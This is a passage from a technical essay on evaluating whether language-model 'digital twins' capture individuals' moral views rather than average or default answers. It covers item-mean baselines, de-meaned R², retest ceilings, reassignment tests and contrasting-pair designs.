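| Model default, 50 | 41 and 57 | 14 and 78 |
| Group average, 40 | 33 and 49 | 12 and 76 |
| Item mean, 30 | 25 and 41 | 10 and 74 |

When $w$ is 0.2, the women end up 16 points apart whichever prior the model uses, though only the first row uses the model default. The narrow gap shows that the prior has a lot of weight, but a reader who sees 41 for Ruth and 57 for Maureen can't tell from the gap alone whether the model has pulled them towards its own view or towards the average person's.

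Shrinkage is often the right thing to do. If $n$ independent pieces of evidence bear on the question, the standard statistical result for the best weight is

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2/n}$$

where $\tau^2$ is how much people's views vary around the prior, and $s^2$ is how much a single piece of evidence tends to mislead. If $s^2$ is four times $\tau^2$, one piece of evidence deserves a weight of 0.2 and sixteen deserve 0.8. The evidence has to be relevant, of course. Sixteen stories about night shifts at the hospital don't add up to one remark about promises.

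For present views, the item mean or a group average can be a reasonable prior, because surveys can check it. A model default is reasonable only as far as it matches what people think. For reflective views, nobody has measured the average, so any prior is partly a guess. The evidence is also weaker, because Ruth's record shows what she thinks now and only indirectly what she would think after reflection. A careful extrapolation might therefore shrink her answer a long way toward the prior. But whoever reports an answer that is four-fifths prior shouldn't present it as Ruth's own view, and should say where the prior came from.

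### Thin evidence or an unused record

The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the base model still has too much influence. They may be right, but a sound predictor with little evidence also varies less than people do.

Imagine a predictor that gives each person the average answer of everyone with the same record. This is the best guess available in the sense that it minimizes squared error. If its predictions correlate with people's real answers at $r$, and people's answers have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then

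$$\text{distance from the item mean} = r\sigma, \qquad \text{distance from the person} = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

with both distances measured as root-mean-squares. Such a predictor is closer to the item mean than to the people whenever $r$ is below about 0.71. At a correlation of 0.2, the two distances would be $0.20\sigma$ and $0.98\sigma$. So a finding that twins lie closer to a generic answer than to their humans is what you would expect even from an excellent predictor that didn't have much to go on.

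The twins in the mega-study moved further from the empty model than the ideal predictor with the same correlation would have. Their distance from the empty model was about 70% of their distance from their humans, compared with about 20% for the ideal predictor. The comparison is rough, because the mega-study reports mean absolute distances and the empty model's answer isn't the item mean. Still, it suggests that much of the twins' movement had little to do with the individual, so the problem wasn't simply that they moved too little.

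Peng and colleagues propose that twins would have overcome the tendency towards sameness if their answers varied as much as people's do. This is a reasonable test for a simulation, where each twin gives one plausible answer and the whole set should look like a real population. It's a poor test for anyone who wants a best guess about Ruth, because a model could pass by adding random differences between people, which would make its guesses about her worse.

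The twins' mean answer to a question differed from the human mean by an average of 0.352 human standard deviations, and the difference was significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. These gaps would have been small if the twins' answers had shrunk towards the human mean. Some of the differences had a recognizable direction. The twins were more likely than their humans to believe that people are fair and can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. These differences suggest a pull towards the model's own leanings, although Peng and colleagues only speculate about where in training those leanings arose.

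Another check is whether $w$ rises when the evidence improves. The personal records in the mega-study probably contained little that would predict people's answers, which partly explains the twins' weak results. The researchers trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to predict each outcome from the same records. Unlike the twins, it could learn from other people's answers to the new question, but its correlation stayed below 0.29 even after training on 650 people.

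In the same comparison, the twins' correlation matched that of an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people, but their accuracy matched that of one trained on only about 75. XGBoost learns the average level of each outcome from real answers, while the twins had to get it elsewhere. They were better at ordering people than at placing them on the scale, as you would expect if their prior pulled their predictions towards the wrong average.

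A tester can check $w$ for a single person by improving the evidence in steps. Ruth's first record might not mention promises. The second adds that she takes promises seriously, the third adds the story of her husband's workshop, and the fourth adds her statement that she would never sell land her father had asked her to keep. If the model uses this evidence, its prediction of her present answer should move towards 5 as the record improves. If it still predicts 41 after the fourth record, thin evidence can't be the reason. The tester should also add ten pages about nursing, which shouldn't make much difference. If the model grows more confident with every extra page, it may be responding to length.

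After doing this for many people, the tester can estimate $w$ and the prior together by plotting each prediction against what the evidence supports and fitting a line. The slope is $w$, and the prior is the point where the line's prediction equals the evidence. In the first row of the table, Ruth and Maureen are 80 points apart in the evidence and 16 points apart in the predictions, so the slope is 0.2, and the line gives a prior of 50. In real tests, the tester has to use people's own answers in place of what the evidence supports. Those answers are noisy, which makes the slope too low, so it's safer to compare slopes between records than to trust a single one. They are also people's current answers, so a good slope doesn't show that the model handles reflection well.

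### Past decisions as a record

A person's past choices could justify a model in inferring how much weight that person gives two competing commitments. Dickerson and colleagues tested this with 132 people, each of whom had decided 40 kidney cases. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The researchers gave a model 20 of each person's decisions as examples and asked it to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. For comparison, they ran the same test without the examples.

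On average, the examples made almost no difference. Mean accuracy across eight models was 58.6% without them and 58.4% with them, where random guessing would get about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 58.5% to 64.2%, but GPT-4o fell from 60.5% to 57.2% and DeepSeek-V3 from 59.9% to 54.4%.

For each person, the researchers then fitted two simple statistical models to the same 20 decisions. A decision tree, which asks a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients, predicted 76.6% of the remaining choices, and a small neural network predicted 82.4%. The examples therefore contained plenty of evidence that most of the language models failed to use. Too little evidence can't explain this result, though it may explain a good part of the mega-study's results.

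Most of the improvement from 58% to 82% seems to come from learning what people in general prefer, and the personal part might be only about five percentage points. In a separate test, Dickerson and colleagues fitted the same two kinds of model to decisions pooled from all 132 people. These models learned one general rule, with nothing about the individual, and still predicted about 77% of the choices. The language model Qwen-3-14B did equally well after further training on the pooled decisions, up from 58%. The comparison is rough because the two tests divided the data differently.

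The gain from fitting a model to each person looks larger when people could also choose to flip a coin. In that case, the neural network predicted 76.1% of choices when fitted to each person and 66.6% when fitted to everyone together. One plausible reason is that people differ a lot in how readily they flip a coin, and a general rule can't capture that.

In terms of the shrinkage formula, training on pooled decisions gives the model a better prior but doesn't increase the weight on the individual's evidence. For example, the models learned that people are sometimes undecided, but not who was undecided about what. Before this training they never chose to flip a coin. Afterwards they did so fairly often, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice.

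The kidney test was also about as favourable as such a test could be, since every example had the same format as the question and varied only three traits. Ruth's record would contain no examples this uniform. But the method works for any question where someone can collect a few dozen similar choices. A researcher can fit one simple statistical model to the person's choices and another to everyone's, then compare how well these two and the language model predict what the person chose. If the model fitted to the person does best, the record contains something personal that the language model has missed.

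### Written value profiles

A record can also be a description. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one language model read a person's past ratings and write a short profile of the values that might explain them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model then used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. For Ruth, the first model might write that she thinks promises bind after death and that she puts family before strangers.

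The researchers measured how much each kind of record helped by comparing prediction errors:

$$I = H(\text{rating} \mid \text{question}) - H(\text{rating} \mid \text{question, information about the person})$$

Each $H$ is the average negative log probability the model gave to the real ratings, so $I$ is how much the information lowers that average. The ratings came from six datasets, four of them large, on subjects such as political opinions, hate speech and the safety of chatbot replies.

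On the large datasets, past ratings helped most. Profiles came next, and the best ones kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. Demographics usually helped least and often added very little, except on American political opinions, where they include the person's party and ideology. Profiles and demographics together generally worked better than either alone. In the mega-study, too, a summary performed about as well as the full record, which was ten times as long.

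Past ratings helped here, while past kidney decisions barely helped, most likely because the predicting model here was trained to use information about a person. Sorensen and colleagues trained it on ratings from half of the people and tested it on the other half, whereas the kidney test only prompted ordinary models. Training also moved the baseline close to the item mean, because even the version with no information about the person had learned from human ratings. The study therefore shows how much each kind of record improves on a good estimate of the average person, but not how far it would move an ordinary chatbot from its defaults.

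Two details limit what the study shows about moral views. First, one of the large datasets contains moral judgments, such as whether it is wrong to refuse a vaccine, but its "raters" are values, rights and duties. It therefore tests whether a model can apply a stated value rather than a real person's mixture of values. Second, the profiles may be less individual than they look. When the researchers sorted people into eight groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile, they could predict political opinions and judgments of chatbot safety about as well as when each person had their own. On the political questions, one group was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal, so such profiles could be group stereotypes. Eight profiles worked much less well for hate speech, which may mean that people's views on it are harder to sort into types.

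The main advantage of a profile is that the person can read it. Ruth can't check how a model weighed three hours of interviews, but she can see the line about family and strangers and say that it's wrong. Its weakness is that a model wrote it. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several different sets of values could explain the same ratings, and that the model may choose among them arbitrarily. It may also choose the ones its training favours, in which case the model's values have replaced Ruth's before anyone asks about the land. A tester can check for this by running the baseline on the profile writer as well, giving it a record with almost nothing in it and seeing which values it still attributes to the person.

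## Scoring what is personal apart from what is average

People agree about many things, so a model can predict their answers quite accurately while treating them all alike. To find out whether a prediction is personal, a tester has to compare it with one that ignores the individual.

### Two predictions with the same accuracy

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carol each rate, from 0 to 100, how wrong it is to break a promise to a living friend and how wrong it is to break one to a friend who has died.

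| | Real answers | Item means for everyone | Real answers plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 and 10 | 80 and 30 | 100 and 20 |
| Ben | 70 and 50 | 80 and 30 | 80 and 60 |
| Carol | 80 and 30 | 80 and 30 | 90 and 40 |

A model that predicts the item means for everyone is exactly right about Carol and misses by 10 and 20 for Anna and Ben. Its average error is 10, so its accuracy (100 minus the average error) is 90. A model that predicts each person's real answer plus 10 always misses by 10, so its accuracy is also 90. But only the second model's predictions show that Anna distinguishes much more sharply than Ben between the living and the dead.

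A correlation can tell the two models apart if it is calculated across people rather than across questions. A correlation across questions checks whether the predictions rise and fall with one person's answers. The item means score a perfect 1 on this for all three people, because everyone gave the first question a higher answer than the second. (With two questions a correlation can only be 1 or −1, but the item means can also score high in long surveys where some questions get high answers from nearly everybody.) A correlation across people checks whether the predictions for one question are higher for the people who gave higher answers. The second model scores 1 on both questions. The item means predict the same answer for everyone, so their correlation is undefined.

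Psychologists who study how people judge one another call the correlation across questions *profile accuracy* and the correlation across people *trait accuracy*. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* warns that trait accuracy is unstable when judges rate only a few people, and mentions studies in which they rated six or even three. A tester who has only Ruth and Maureen can't use trait accuracy.

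Digital twins do much better on correlations across questions than on correlations across people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested six language models on 17 tasks from an earlier survey of the people in the mega-study. Average accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, and the correlations across questions were medium to large. The correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were within the range that random answers would produce.

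### Cronbach and the judging of persons

Psychologists had the same problem with human judges in the 1950s. In a typical experiment, a judge filled out a questionnaire as he thought another person had, and researchers treated the agreement between their answers as a measure of empathy or social sensitivity. Cronbach's 1954 technical report, *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, which became a well-known article the next year, showed that this agreement mixes several abilities.

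Cronbach split the judge's squared error into four parts. *Elevation* is how well the judge matches the general level of people's answers, and *stereotype accuracy* is how well he predicts which questions get higher answers on average. A judge could do well on both without having met any of the people he is judging. *Differential elevation* is how well he predicts which people give higher answers overall. *Differential accuracy* is how well he predicts whose answer to a particular question is unusually high or low, given that person's overall level and the question's average.

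Cronbach illustrated this with eight applicants for interviewing jobs at Cornell, who interviewed one another and then predicted each other's answers to eight questions. Their predictions of the average answer to each question had a mean correlation of about 0.74 with the actual averages, but their predictions of individual differences generally correlated weakly with the actual differences. Cronbach pointed out that eight people are too few to support a general conclusion.

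His algebra also shows how far a judge should go in treating people as different. Suppose people's deviations on a question have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the judge's predicted deviations have a standard deviation of $s$, and the two correlate at $r$. If the judge has the average right, the mean squared error is

$$s^2 + \sigma^2 - 2rs\sigma$$

This is smallest when $s = r\sigma$. Once $s$ is greater than $2r\sigma$, predicting the item mean for everyone would have been more accurate. Take IQ scores, with a standard deviation of 16, and a judge whose estimates correlate with the real scores at 0.4. The estimates should have a standard deviation of only 6.4. If the judge spreads them as widely as the real scores, the squared error is about 307, compared with 256 for giving everyone the average, even though the judge has real information. Cronbach cites a finding by the psychologist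 N. L. Gage that judges predicted a stranger's answers better when they described the typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the individual.

Later researchers often use two components. *Normative accuracy* is how well a judge's impression of someone matches the average person, and *distinctive accuracy* is how well it captures the ways in which that someone differs from the average. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, measured both in 547 people who met in short conversations and rated each other's personalities. In simplified form, they fitted

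$$\text{rating} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{item mean} + \beta_2 \times \text{the target's deviation} + \text{error}$$

where the item means and deviations come from people's ratings of themselves. The estimate for $\beta_1$ was 0.82 and the estimate for $\beta_2$ was 0.09. In other words, if a woman rated herself one point more anxious than the average person does, the strangers who met her rated her only 0.09 points more anxious. Earlier studies of first impressions found between 0.75 and 0.96 for normative accuracy and between 0.07 and 0.21 for distinctive accuracy. People are evidently not very good at this after a few minutes either.

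The average person's description of themselves is also flattering, so a judge who thinks well of everybody gets a high normative score. Wood and Furr (2015), in *The Correlates of Similarity Estimates are Often Misleadingly Positive*, call this the normative-desirability confound. When Tissera and colleagues added a separate term for how desirable each trait is and used ratings from people close to the target, the normative slope was only 0.35 and the desirability slope was 0.73. The same confound probably affects moral questions. A model trained to be considerate will produce considerate answers, and people like to give considerate answers about themselves, so the two can agree even if the model used nothing in the record.

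### The item mean as a baseline

The *item-mean baseline* predicts each person's answer with the average of other people's answers to the same question. It is easy to calculate wherever a survey exists, but researchers have rarely used it to test language models. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for human respondents. Of the 52 empirical papers that supported the practice, six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none reported this baseline. One of the six is Park and colleagues' much-cited study of about 1,000 people, whose interview-based agents reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. Without the baseline, it's hard to tell how much of that accuracy comes from capturing what is particular to each person rather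 than how people answer on average.

Ahn and colleagues applied the baseline to four public datasets. The mega-study and Twin-2K-500, the earlier survey that supplied its personal records, draw on the same pool of people. SocSci210 combines 210 social science experiments, and ANES is an American election survey. For each dataset, they scored the model from the original study. They also calculated *de-meaned R²*, shown in the last column, which measures how well the model predicts deviations.

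| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The baseline was more accurate than the model in all four studies. The studies define accuracy differently, so only figures within a row are comparable. In the mega-study, the baseline (the item means) also had a higher correlation across questions for a single person, averaging 0.415 compared with 0.350 for GPT-4.1.

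Comparing twins with the average answer changes how earlier results look. Twin-2K-500 compared its twins with how well people reproduced their own answers on a second occasion. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction, the twins reached 89.0% of that accuracy, while predicting the mean answer to each item reached 92.6%.

The baseline has an advantage because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which the models didn't have. A model can still be useful for a new question with no survey data, where an item mean can't be calculated and the model's guess may be the best available. But if a model is claimed to capture individuals, it should predict their answers better than a baseline that makes the same prediction for everyone.

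GPT-4.1 lost to the baseline even though it had some personal information and the baseline had none. Part of the reason is that it often got the general level of answers wrong, by an average of 8.6 points per question. Cronbach's formula suggests a second reason, which is that the twins differed from one another too much for the little that the model had picked up about each person. After correcting for the errors of level, GPT-4.1's predicted deviations correlated with the real ones at about 0.24. At that correlation, squared error is smallest when predictions vary about a quarter as much as people do, and once they vary more than about half as much, the item mean has the smaller squared error. GPT-4.1's predictions typically varied 63% as much. This is only a rough estimate, because the accuracy scores use absolute errors and 63% is a median across questions.

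### Scoring the deviations

De-meaned R² is simple to calculate. If person $p$ gives answer $z_{pi}$ to question $i$, the model predicts $\hat z_{pi}$, and the human item mean is $\bar z_i$, the score is

$$R^2_{\text{dm}} = \text{Corr}^2\big(z_{pi} - \bar z_i,\ \hat z_{pi} - \bar z_i\big)$$

across all pairs of people and questions. Anna's deviations are +10 and −20, Ben's are −10 and +20, and Carol's are both 0. The model that adds 10 to every real answer gets the full score of 1, since its deviations rise and fall exactly with theirs. The model that predicts the item means has no deviations, so it earns nothing.

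The score fails to detect two kinds of error. Correlation doesn't measure size, so a model could predict deviations a tenth as large as the real ones and still get 1. Squaring removes the sign, so a model that swapped Anna's answers with Ben's would also get 1. A tester should also report the unsquared correlation and the spread of the predictions.

Random variation in a model's output lowers the score. In the mega-study, GPT-4.1 with the full record scored 3.05% at its default temperature and 4.44% at temperature zero. Someone who has to use a higher temperature could average several runs for each person before scoring.

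A more serious limitation is that a good score can come from group stereotypes. Suppose a model predicts 40 on the land question for every retired nurse and 25 for every young engineer, and these are the true group averages. Its predicted deviations will correlate with the real ones, even though it used no information about each person beyond their group. The mega-study results suggest that this happens a lot. De-meaned R² was 0.10% without any record, 2.19% with demographics alone and 4.44% with the full record, so demographics alone produced about half of the final score. The 10.8% for ANES is also uneven across topics, since GPT-3 explained 21% of the variation in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 0.05% in patriotism.

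The obvious remedy is to subtract a group average instead of the item mean. The average for retired nurses like Ruth and Maureen is 40, so Ruth's reflective answer of 5 is 35 points below it and Maureen's 85 is 45 points above. A model can only predict these differences from information that distinguishes each woman from the group. Averages are noisy in small groups, so each group needs a reasonable number of people.

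### How much there is to predict

A score of 5% could mean that the model misses nearly everything personal, or that people's answers change so much that nobody could do better. To tell which, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions twice. Twin-2K-500 did this with a median gap of about four weeks, and Ahn and colleagues used 49 of the repeated questions.

They first split each deviation into a stable part, which is the same on both occasions, and noise, which changes between them. They then split the stable part into the *person signal*, which is someone's general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people, and the *person-by-item signal*, which is what remains on each question. Anna's deviations of +10 and −20 average −5, so if she would give the same answers next month, her person signal is −5 and her person-by-item signals are +15 and −15.

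| Part of the deviation | Share of the variance | How much the model recovered | How much the person's earlier answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |
| Person signal | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |

The stable parts add up to 61.2%. This is the *retest ceiling*, the highest de-meaned R² that any predictor could reach on these questions if noise is truly unpredictable. The model's 5.3% is about 9% of it, so changeable answers explain only a small part of the failure. (People who remembered their first answers would make the ceiling somewhat too high.)

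People's own earlier answers also fall short of 100%, because the earlier answers contain noise too. A single answer to a question should recover about

$$\frac{54.8}{54.8 + 37.5} \approx 59\%$$

of the person-by-item signal, where 37.5 is the share of the variance that comes from noise on individual questions. That's very close to the 58% that the researchers measured. By the same arithmetic, the average of two earlier answers would recover about 74%, provided that the noise in them is independent. When a tester scores a model against people's present answers, it's therefore worth asking the important questions more than once.

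Extrapolation depends mostly on the person-by-item signal. Ruth may tend to give firm answers to everything, and a general description of her personality might capture that. Her view that promises bind after death is specific to one question and doesn't help much in predicting her other answers. A record can help predict such a view only if it contains something related. On ten questions about people's own support for government policies, the model recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal. On the 29 questions outside the policy task, it recovered less than 1%, though the signal itself was nearly as large. Similarly, when Zhang and Ma's twins answered personality questions, the answers most relevant to personality worked almost as well as the full record, and demographics worked much worse.

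Ahn and colleagues can't say whether the records lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. They also fit a ridge regression, a simple statistical method, to the same records. It reached a de-meaned R² of 15.4% in Twin-2K-500 and 9.0% in the mega-study, two to three times the language model's score. The regression had learned from other people's answers to each question, so the comparison is unequal, but it shows that the records contained more information than the model extracted. Both methods still missed most of the stable signal.

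The main analyses use models from GPT-3 to GPT-4.1, which are now old. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, which scored about the same with the mega-study records. GPT-5 (2.2%) and Gemini 3 Pro (2.8%) did worse than GPT-4.1 at its default temperature (3.05%), and a DeepSeek model (3.4%) did slightly better. Zhang and Ma's tests included DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, and the correlations across people stayed low. The best current models may still use a record more effectively.

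The retest ceiling applies only to present answers. Ruth might give the same answer every month for years, then drop it the first time she hears a good objection. Someone else's answer might vary from month to month because they haven't thought about the question, and might become stable once they do. Reflection could therefore remove some of the stable signal as well as some of the noise. Nobody has measured the corresponding ceiling for reflective judgments.

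### Giving the predictions to the wrong people

A *reassignment test* scores each prediction against a different person's answers. Suppose Anna gets the prediction for Ben, Ben gets the one for Carol, and Carol gets the one for Anna. The accuracy of the model that adds 10 to every real answer falls from 90 to 80, and it falls by the same amount if the predictions rotate in the opposite direction. The model that predicts the item means stays at 90, because it predicts the same answers for everyone. The loss of accuracy measures how much the predictions depended on being matched to the right person.

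In the mega-study, Ahn and colleagues shuffled GPT-4.1's predictions 10,000 times among people who had taken part in the same study. The de-meaned R² fell from 4.44% to an average of 0.002% and never exceeded 0.036%. The small score therefore came from the records, because an accident of the scoring or the questions would have persisted in at least some of the shuffles.

With this many people, even a tiny personal component passes the test easily, so a tester should report the size of the drop as well as its statistical significance. Ordinary reassignment also can't separate the individual from the group. Ruth's prediction will fit a young engineer badly even if it contains only what is typical of retired nurses. Reassigning predictions only among people of similar age, region and politics is a stricter test, and giving Ruth's prediction to Maureen is the strictest version available for the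 land question.

### What fine-tuning improved and what it lost

If a model's predictions are too generic, an obvious idea is to train it further on real people's answers. The mega-study and Twin-2K-500 both tried this, and Ahn and colleagues compared the results with those of the untuned models.

| | Mega-study, before and after | Twin-2K-500, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of predictions, as a share of the human spread | 63%, then 93% | 58%, then 72% |
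| Variance explained through the person-by-item signal | 4.3%, then 1.7% | 5.7%, then 0.5% |
| Correlation with human item means | 0.77, then 0.59 | 0.70, then 0.29 |

The fine-tuned twins varied more like real people, but they resembled their own humans less. The spread alone would have made the training look like a fix for the twins' sameness. In the mega-study, the average error in the item means also rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points, though it was only 9.5 for a version that had to answer in a fixed format. The only improvement in personal prediction was a small rise, from 1.6% to 2.2%, in the variance that GPT-4.1 explained through people's general tendency to answer high or low after it was fine-tuned.

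The researchers don't establish why this happened. Perhaps a model that trains on individual answers learns how widely people differ faster than it learns which details in a record predict the differences. It could then produce realistically varied answers while assigning them to people more or less arbitrarily. Zhang and Ma got a similar result without training. They used a partly random procedure to adjust the twins' answers so that the distribution matched the human one, and the correlations across people consistently fell.

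Fine-tuning can also look successful when the test questions resemble the training questions. One version of a Qwen model trained on 170 of the 210 studies in SocSci210 had a de-meaned R² of 7.6% on those studies and 0.7% on the other 40. GPT-4o-mini, with no such training, scored 1.5% and 1.8%. Training may have worked for Sorensen and colleagues' value profiles and for the kidney cases partly because the test closely resembled the training. A question about what Ruth would think after reflection has no human answers to train on, so it is more like the 40 studies left out of training.

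### Scoring when nobody knows the average reflective answer

Testers usually don't have the item means for reflective judgments. If they subtract the averages of people's present answers instead, a model can again score well by predicting only the average reflective answer. Suppose reflection raises the average answer by 20 points on half the questions and lowers it by 20 on the other half, and people's reflective answers to each question have a standard deviation of 15 around the new average. Subtracting the old averages leaves the shared changes in both the real answers and the predictions. A model that predicts the new average for everyone would then get a de-meaned R² of 64% without distinguishing one person from another.

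If some people have gone through the reflection, the tester can use their average answer to each question. Fifty people whose answers have a standard deviation of 30 would give a mean for each question with a standard error of about 4 points, which is good enough for many purposes. The tester can also calculate a correlation across people for each question and then average the correlations. This method doesn't need an outside estimate of the mean, because adding a constant to everyone's answer doesn't change a correlation.

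When no reflective answers exist, the model's own average can partly replace the human one. The tester runs the same extrapolation for a hundred varied people and subtracts the average result. If that average is 50 and the model gives 41 for Ruth and 57 for Maureen, their predicted deviations are −9 and +7. Ahn and colleagues centred predictions of present answers this way in the mega-study, and the score rose only from 4.4% to 5.7%. Some increase is expected, because subtracting the model's average removes its errors about the general level. However, they also had human answers, with a human mean to subtract. Without human answers, the tester can see how the model distinguishes Ruth from Maureen but not whether it does so correctly. To compare two people on the same question, the tester doesn't need an average, since subtracting the same number from both answers leaves the difference unchanged.

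A reassignment test needs no item mean either, only some way of scoring how well an extrapolation fits a person. Let $f(p,q)$ be the fit between person $p$ and the extrapolation that the model wrote for person $q$. Then

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\left[f(p,p) - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{q \neq p} f(p,q)\right]$$

is how much better the $N$ extrapolations fit their own subjects than they fit other people. The score $f$ could come from a close friend who reads several extrapolations without knowing whose they are. Suppose Ruth's sister gives the partial sale 8 out of 10 as a description of what Ruth would decide. That looks like strong support until she reads the extrapolations for nine other people, finds the same compromise in all of them, and gives each of those an 8 as well. Ruth then adds nothing to $G$.

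## Comparing extrapolations for contrasting people

Nobody knows what Ruth would decide about the land after reflection, so nobody can mark her extrapolation right or wrong. But a tester can compare extrapolations within a *contrasting pair*, two people chosen because they differ in known commitments, as Ruth and Maureen do. This doesn't require a correct answer for either person. If a model is using people's records, its answers should differ between some people and match between others, and the tester can say in advance which.

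### Four kinds of pair

Ruth and Maureen have the same demographic traits but different commitments. The tester also needs a pair with the opposite pattern. Suppose Daniel is a 29-year-old software engineer who promised his dying grandfather to keep some land. He agrees with Ruth about promises to the dead and how much people owe to strangers.

The other two comparisons need only Ruth's record. In one, the tester changes a single commitment, so that Ruth now says a promise ends when the person who received it dies. In the other, the tester changes a detail of similar length that shouldn't affect the answer, such as her favourite hymn.

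| Pair | Personal extrapolator | Stereotyper | Model repeating its default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same demographics, different commitments (Ruth and Maureen) | Far apart | Close | Close |
| Different demographics, same commitments (Ruth and Daniel) | Close | Far apart | Close |
| One record with a single commitment changed | Far apart where the commitment matters | Close | Close |
| Two nearly identical records | Close | Close | Close |

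A stereotyper gives different answers for Ruth and Daniel because retired nurses typically answer 40 on the land question and young engineers 25, but it can't tell Ruth from Maureen. The tester uses the nearly identical records to catch a model whose answers jump whenever the text changes. If tested only on Ruth and Maureen, that model would seem to tailor its answers closely to each person. These records don't distinguish the three models in the table.

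A tester who changes a commitment should also change everything in the record that depends on it. If Ruth's record still contains the story about keeping her husband's workshop after he died, the story contradicts the edited statement, and a model could reasonably give the edit little weight. It also helps to make a second version that changes only the story and leaves out any explicit statement about promises, because a model can pass the version with the statement by repeating it. Finally, the tester should ask a question unrelated to promises, such as whether Ruth would want her hospital to hire more night staff, and check that the answer doesn't change.

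There are two legitimate reasons why a model might predict similar answers for Ruth and Maureen. First, if it finds little about promises in either record, it should shrink both predictions towards the same prior. The tester can fix this by editing a record to make the commitment as plain as they like. Second, the two women might really agree after reflection. The tester can't rule this out with one pair, but it becomes less believable if the model also predicts similar answers for twenty other pairs who disagree about different things. The most useful questions are those whose answers each person says would depend on the commitment.

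Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. A tester who recruits only such people will probably overestimate how accurate a model is for others.

### Distance between people and distance between reruns

A gap between Ruth's extrapolation and Maureen's means little until the tester knows how much Ruth's varies from run to run. The tester can run the extrapolation twenty times for each person, each time in a fresh conversation, and compare the differences between the two people with the differences between runs for the same person.

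If the answers are numbers, squared distances make the comparison simple. Suppose the model's answers for Ruth have mean $\mu_R$ and variance $\sigma_R^2$, and those for Maureen have mean $\mu_M$ and variance $\sigma_M^2$. Then, on average,

$$\text{squared distance between the two women} = (\mu_R-\mu_M)^2+\sigma_R^2+\sigma_M^2$$

$$\text{squared distance between two runs for one woman} = 2\sigma_R^2 \ \text{ or } \ 2\sigma_M^2$$

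Subtracting the average of the two rerun distances from the distance between the women leaves $(\mu_R-\mu_M)^2$, the part that variation between reruns can't explain. If the model averages 41 for Ruth and 57 for Maureen, and each woman's runs have a standard deviation of 6, the squared distance is 328 between the women and 72 between reruns. The difference is 256, so the gap between the averages is 16 points. With a standard deviation of 20, the gap would still be 16 points, but a single run for each woman would put them in the wrong order about 29% of the time (assuming a normal distribution). That error rate matters if Ruth will see only one answer.

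Models differ greatly in how much their answers vary between runs. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025), 15 models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire while playing 100 different personas, each defined by a short character description. Each model answered the 30 questions ten times per persona, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average standard deviation between reruns was about 0.009 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.30 for Grok 4. The spread between personas varied much less across models, from 0.66 to 1.04. A gap of 0.3 between two people would therefore be about 30 times the rerun variation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but no larger than the rerun variation for Grok 4.

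This makes the ratio of the two distances a poor way to rank models. A model can score well on it by being repeatable, even if it separates people no better than other models do. Lowering the temperature also raises the ratio. Costa and colleagues found that variation between reruns falls quickly as the temperature falls, while the spread between personas changes only moderately. Near a temperature of zero, almost any gap will look large compared with the variation between reruns. The distance between the two versions of Ruth's record with different hymns is then a better baseline, because a low temperature doesn't stop a model from reacting to irrelevant text.

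In tests of four models on moral disputes, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the story's point of view flipped 21–27% of verdicts. If Ruth's record is a transcript in her own words and Maureen's is a summary someone else wrote, the format alone could make their extrapolations differ. The tester should put both records in the same form.

The model's settings should also stay the same for both people. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared majority verdicts from the same models with and without extended reasoning. Turning reasoning on changed 1% of verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. The ethical framework a model cited changed more often than its verdict, in 11% of cases for GPT-5.5. Stated reasons are therefore probably noisier than conclusions, so a tester who compares both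 should calculate a separate rerun distance for each.

### Blind matching by an outside judge

Many extrapolations are paragraphs, and the difference between two paragraphs is harder to measure than the difference between two numbers. An outside judge can instead read Ruth's and Maureen's records, then read the two extrapolations, unlabeled and in random order, and decide which belongs to which woman. This applies the logic of the reassignment test without a scoring formula, and the judge doesn't have to know what either woman would really conclude.

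A judge who guesses will be right half the time. Over ten pairs, the probability of getting nine or more right by guessing is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}}=\frac{10+1}{1{,}024}=\frac{11}{1{,}024}\approx 1.1\%$$

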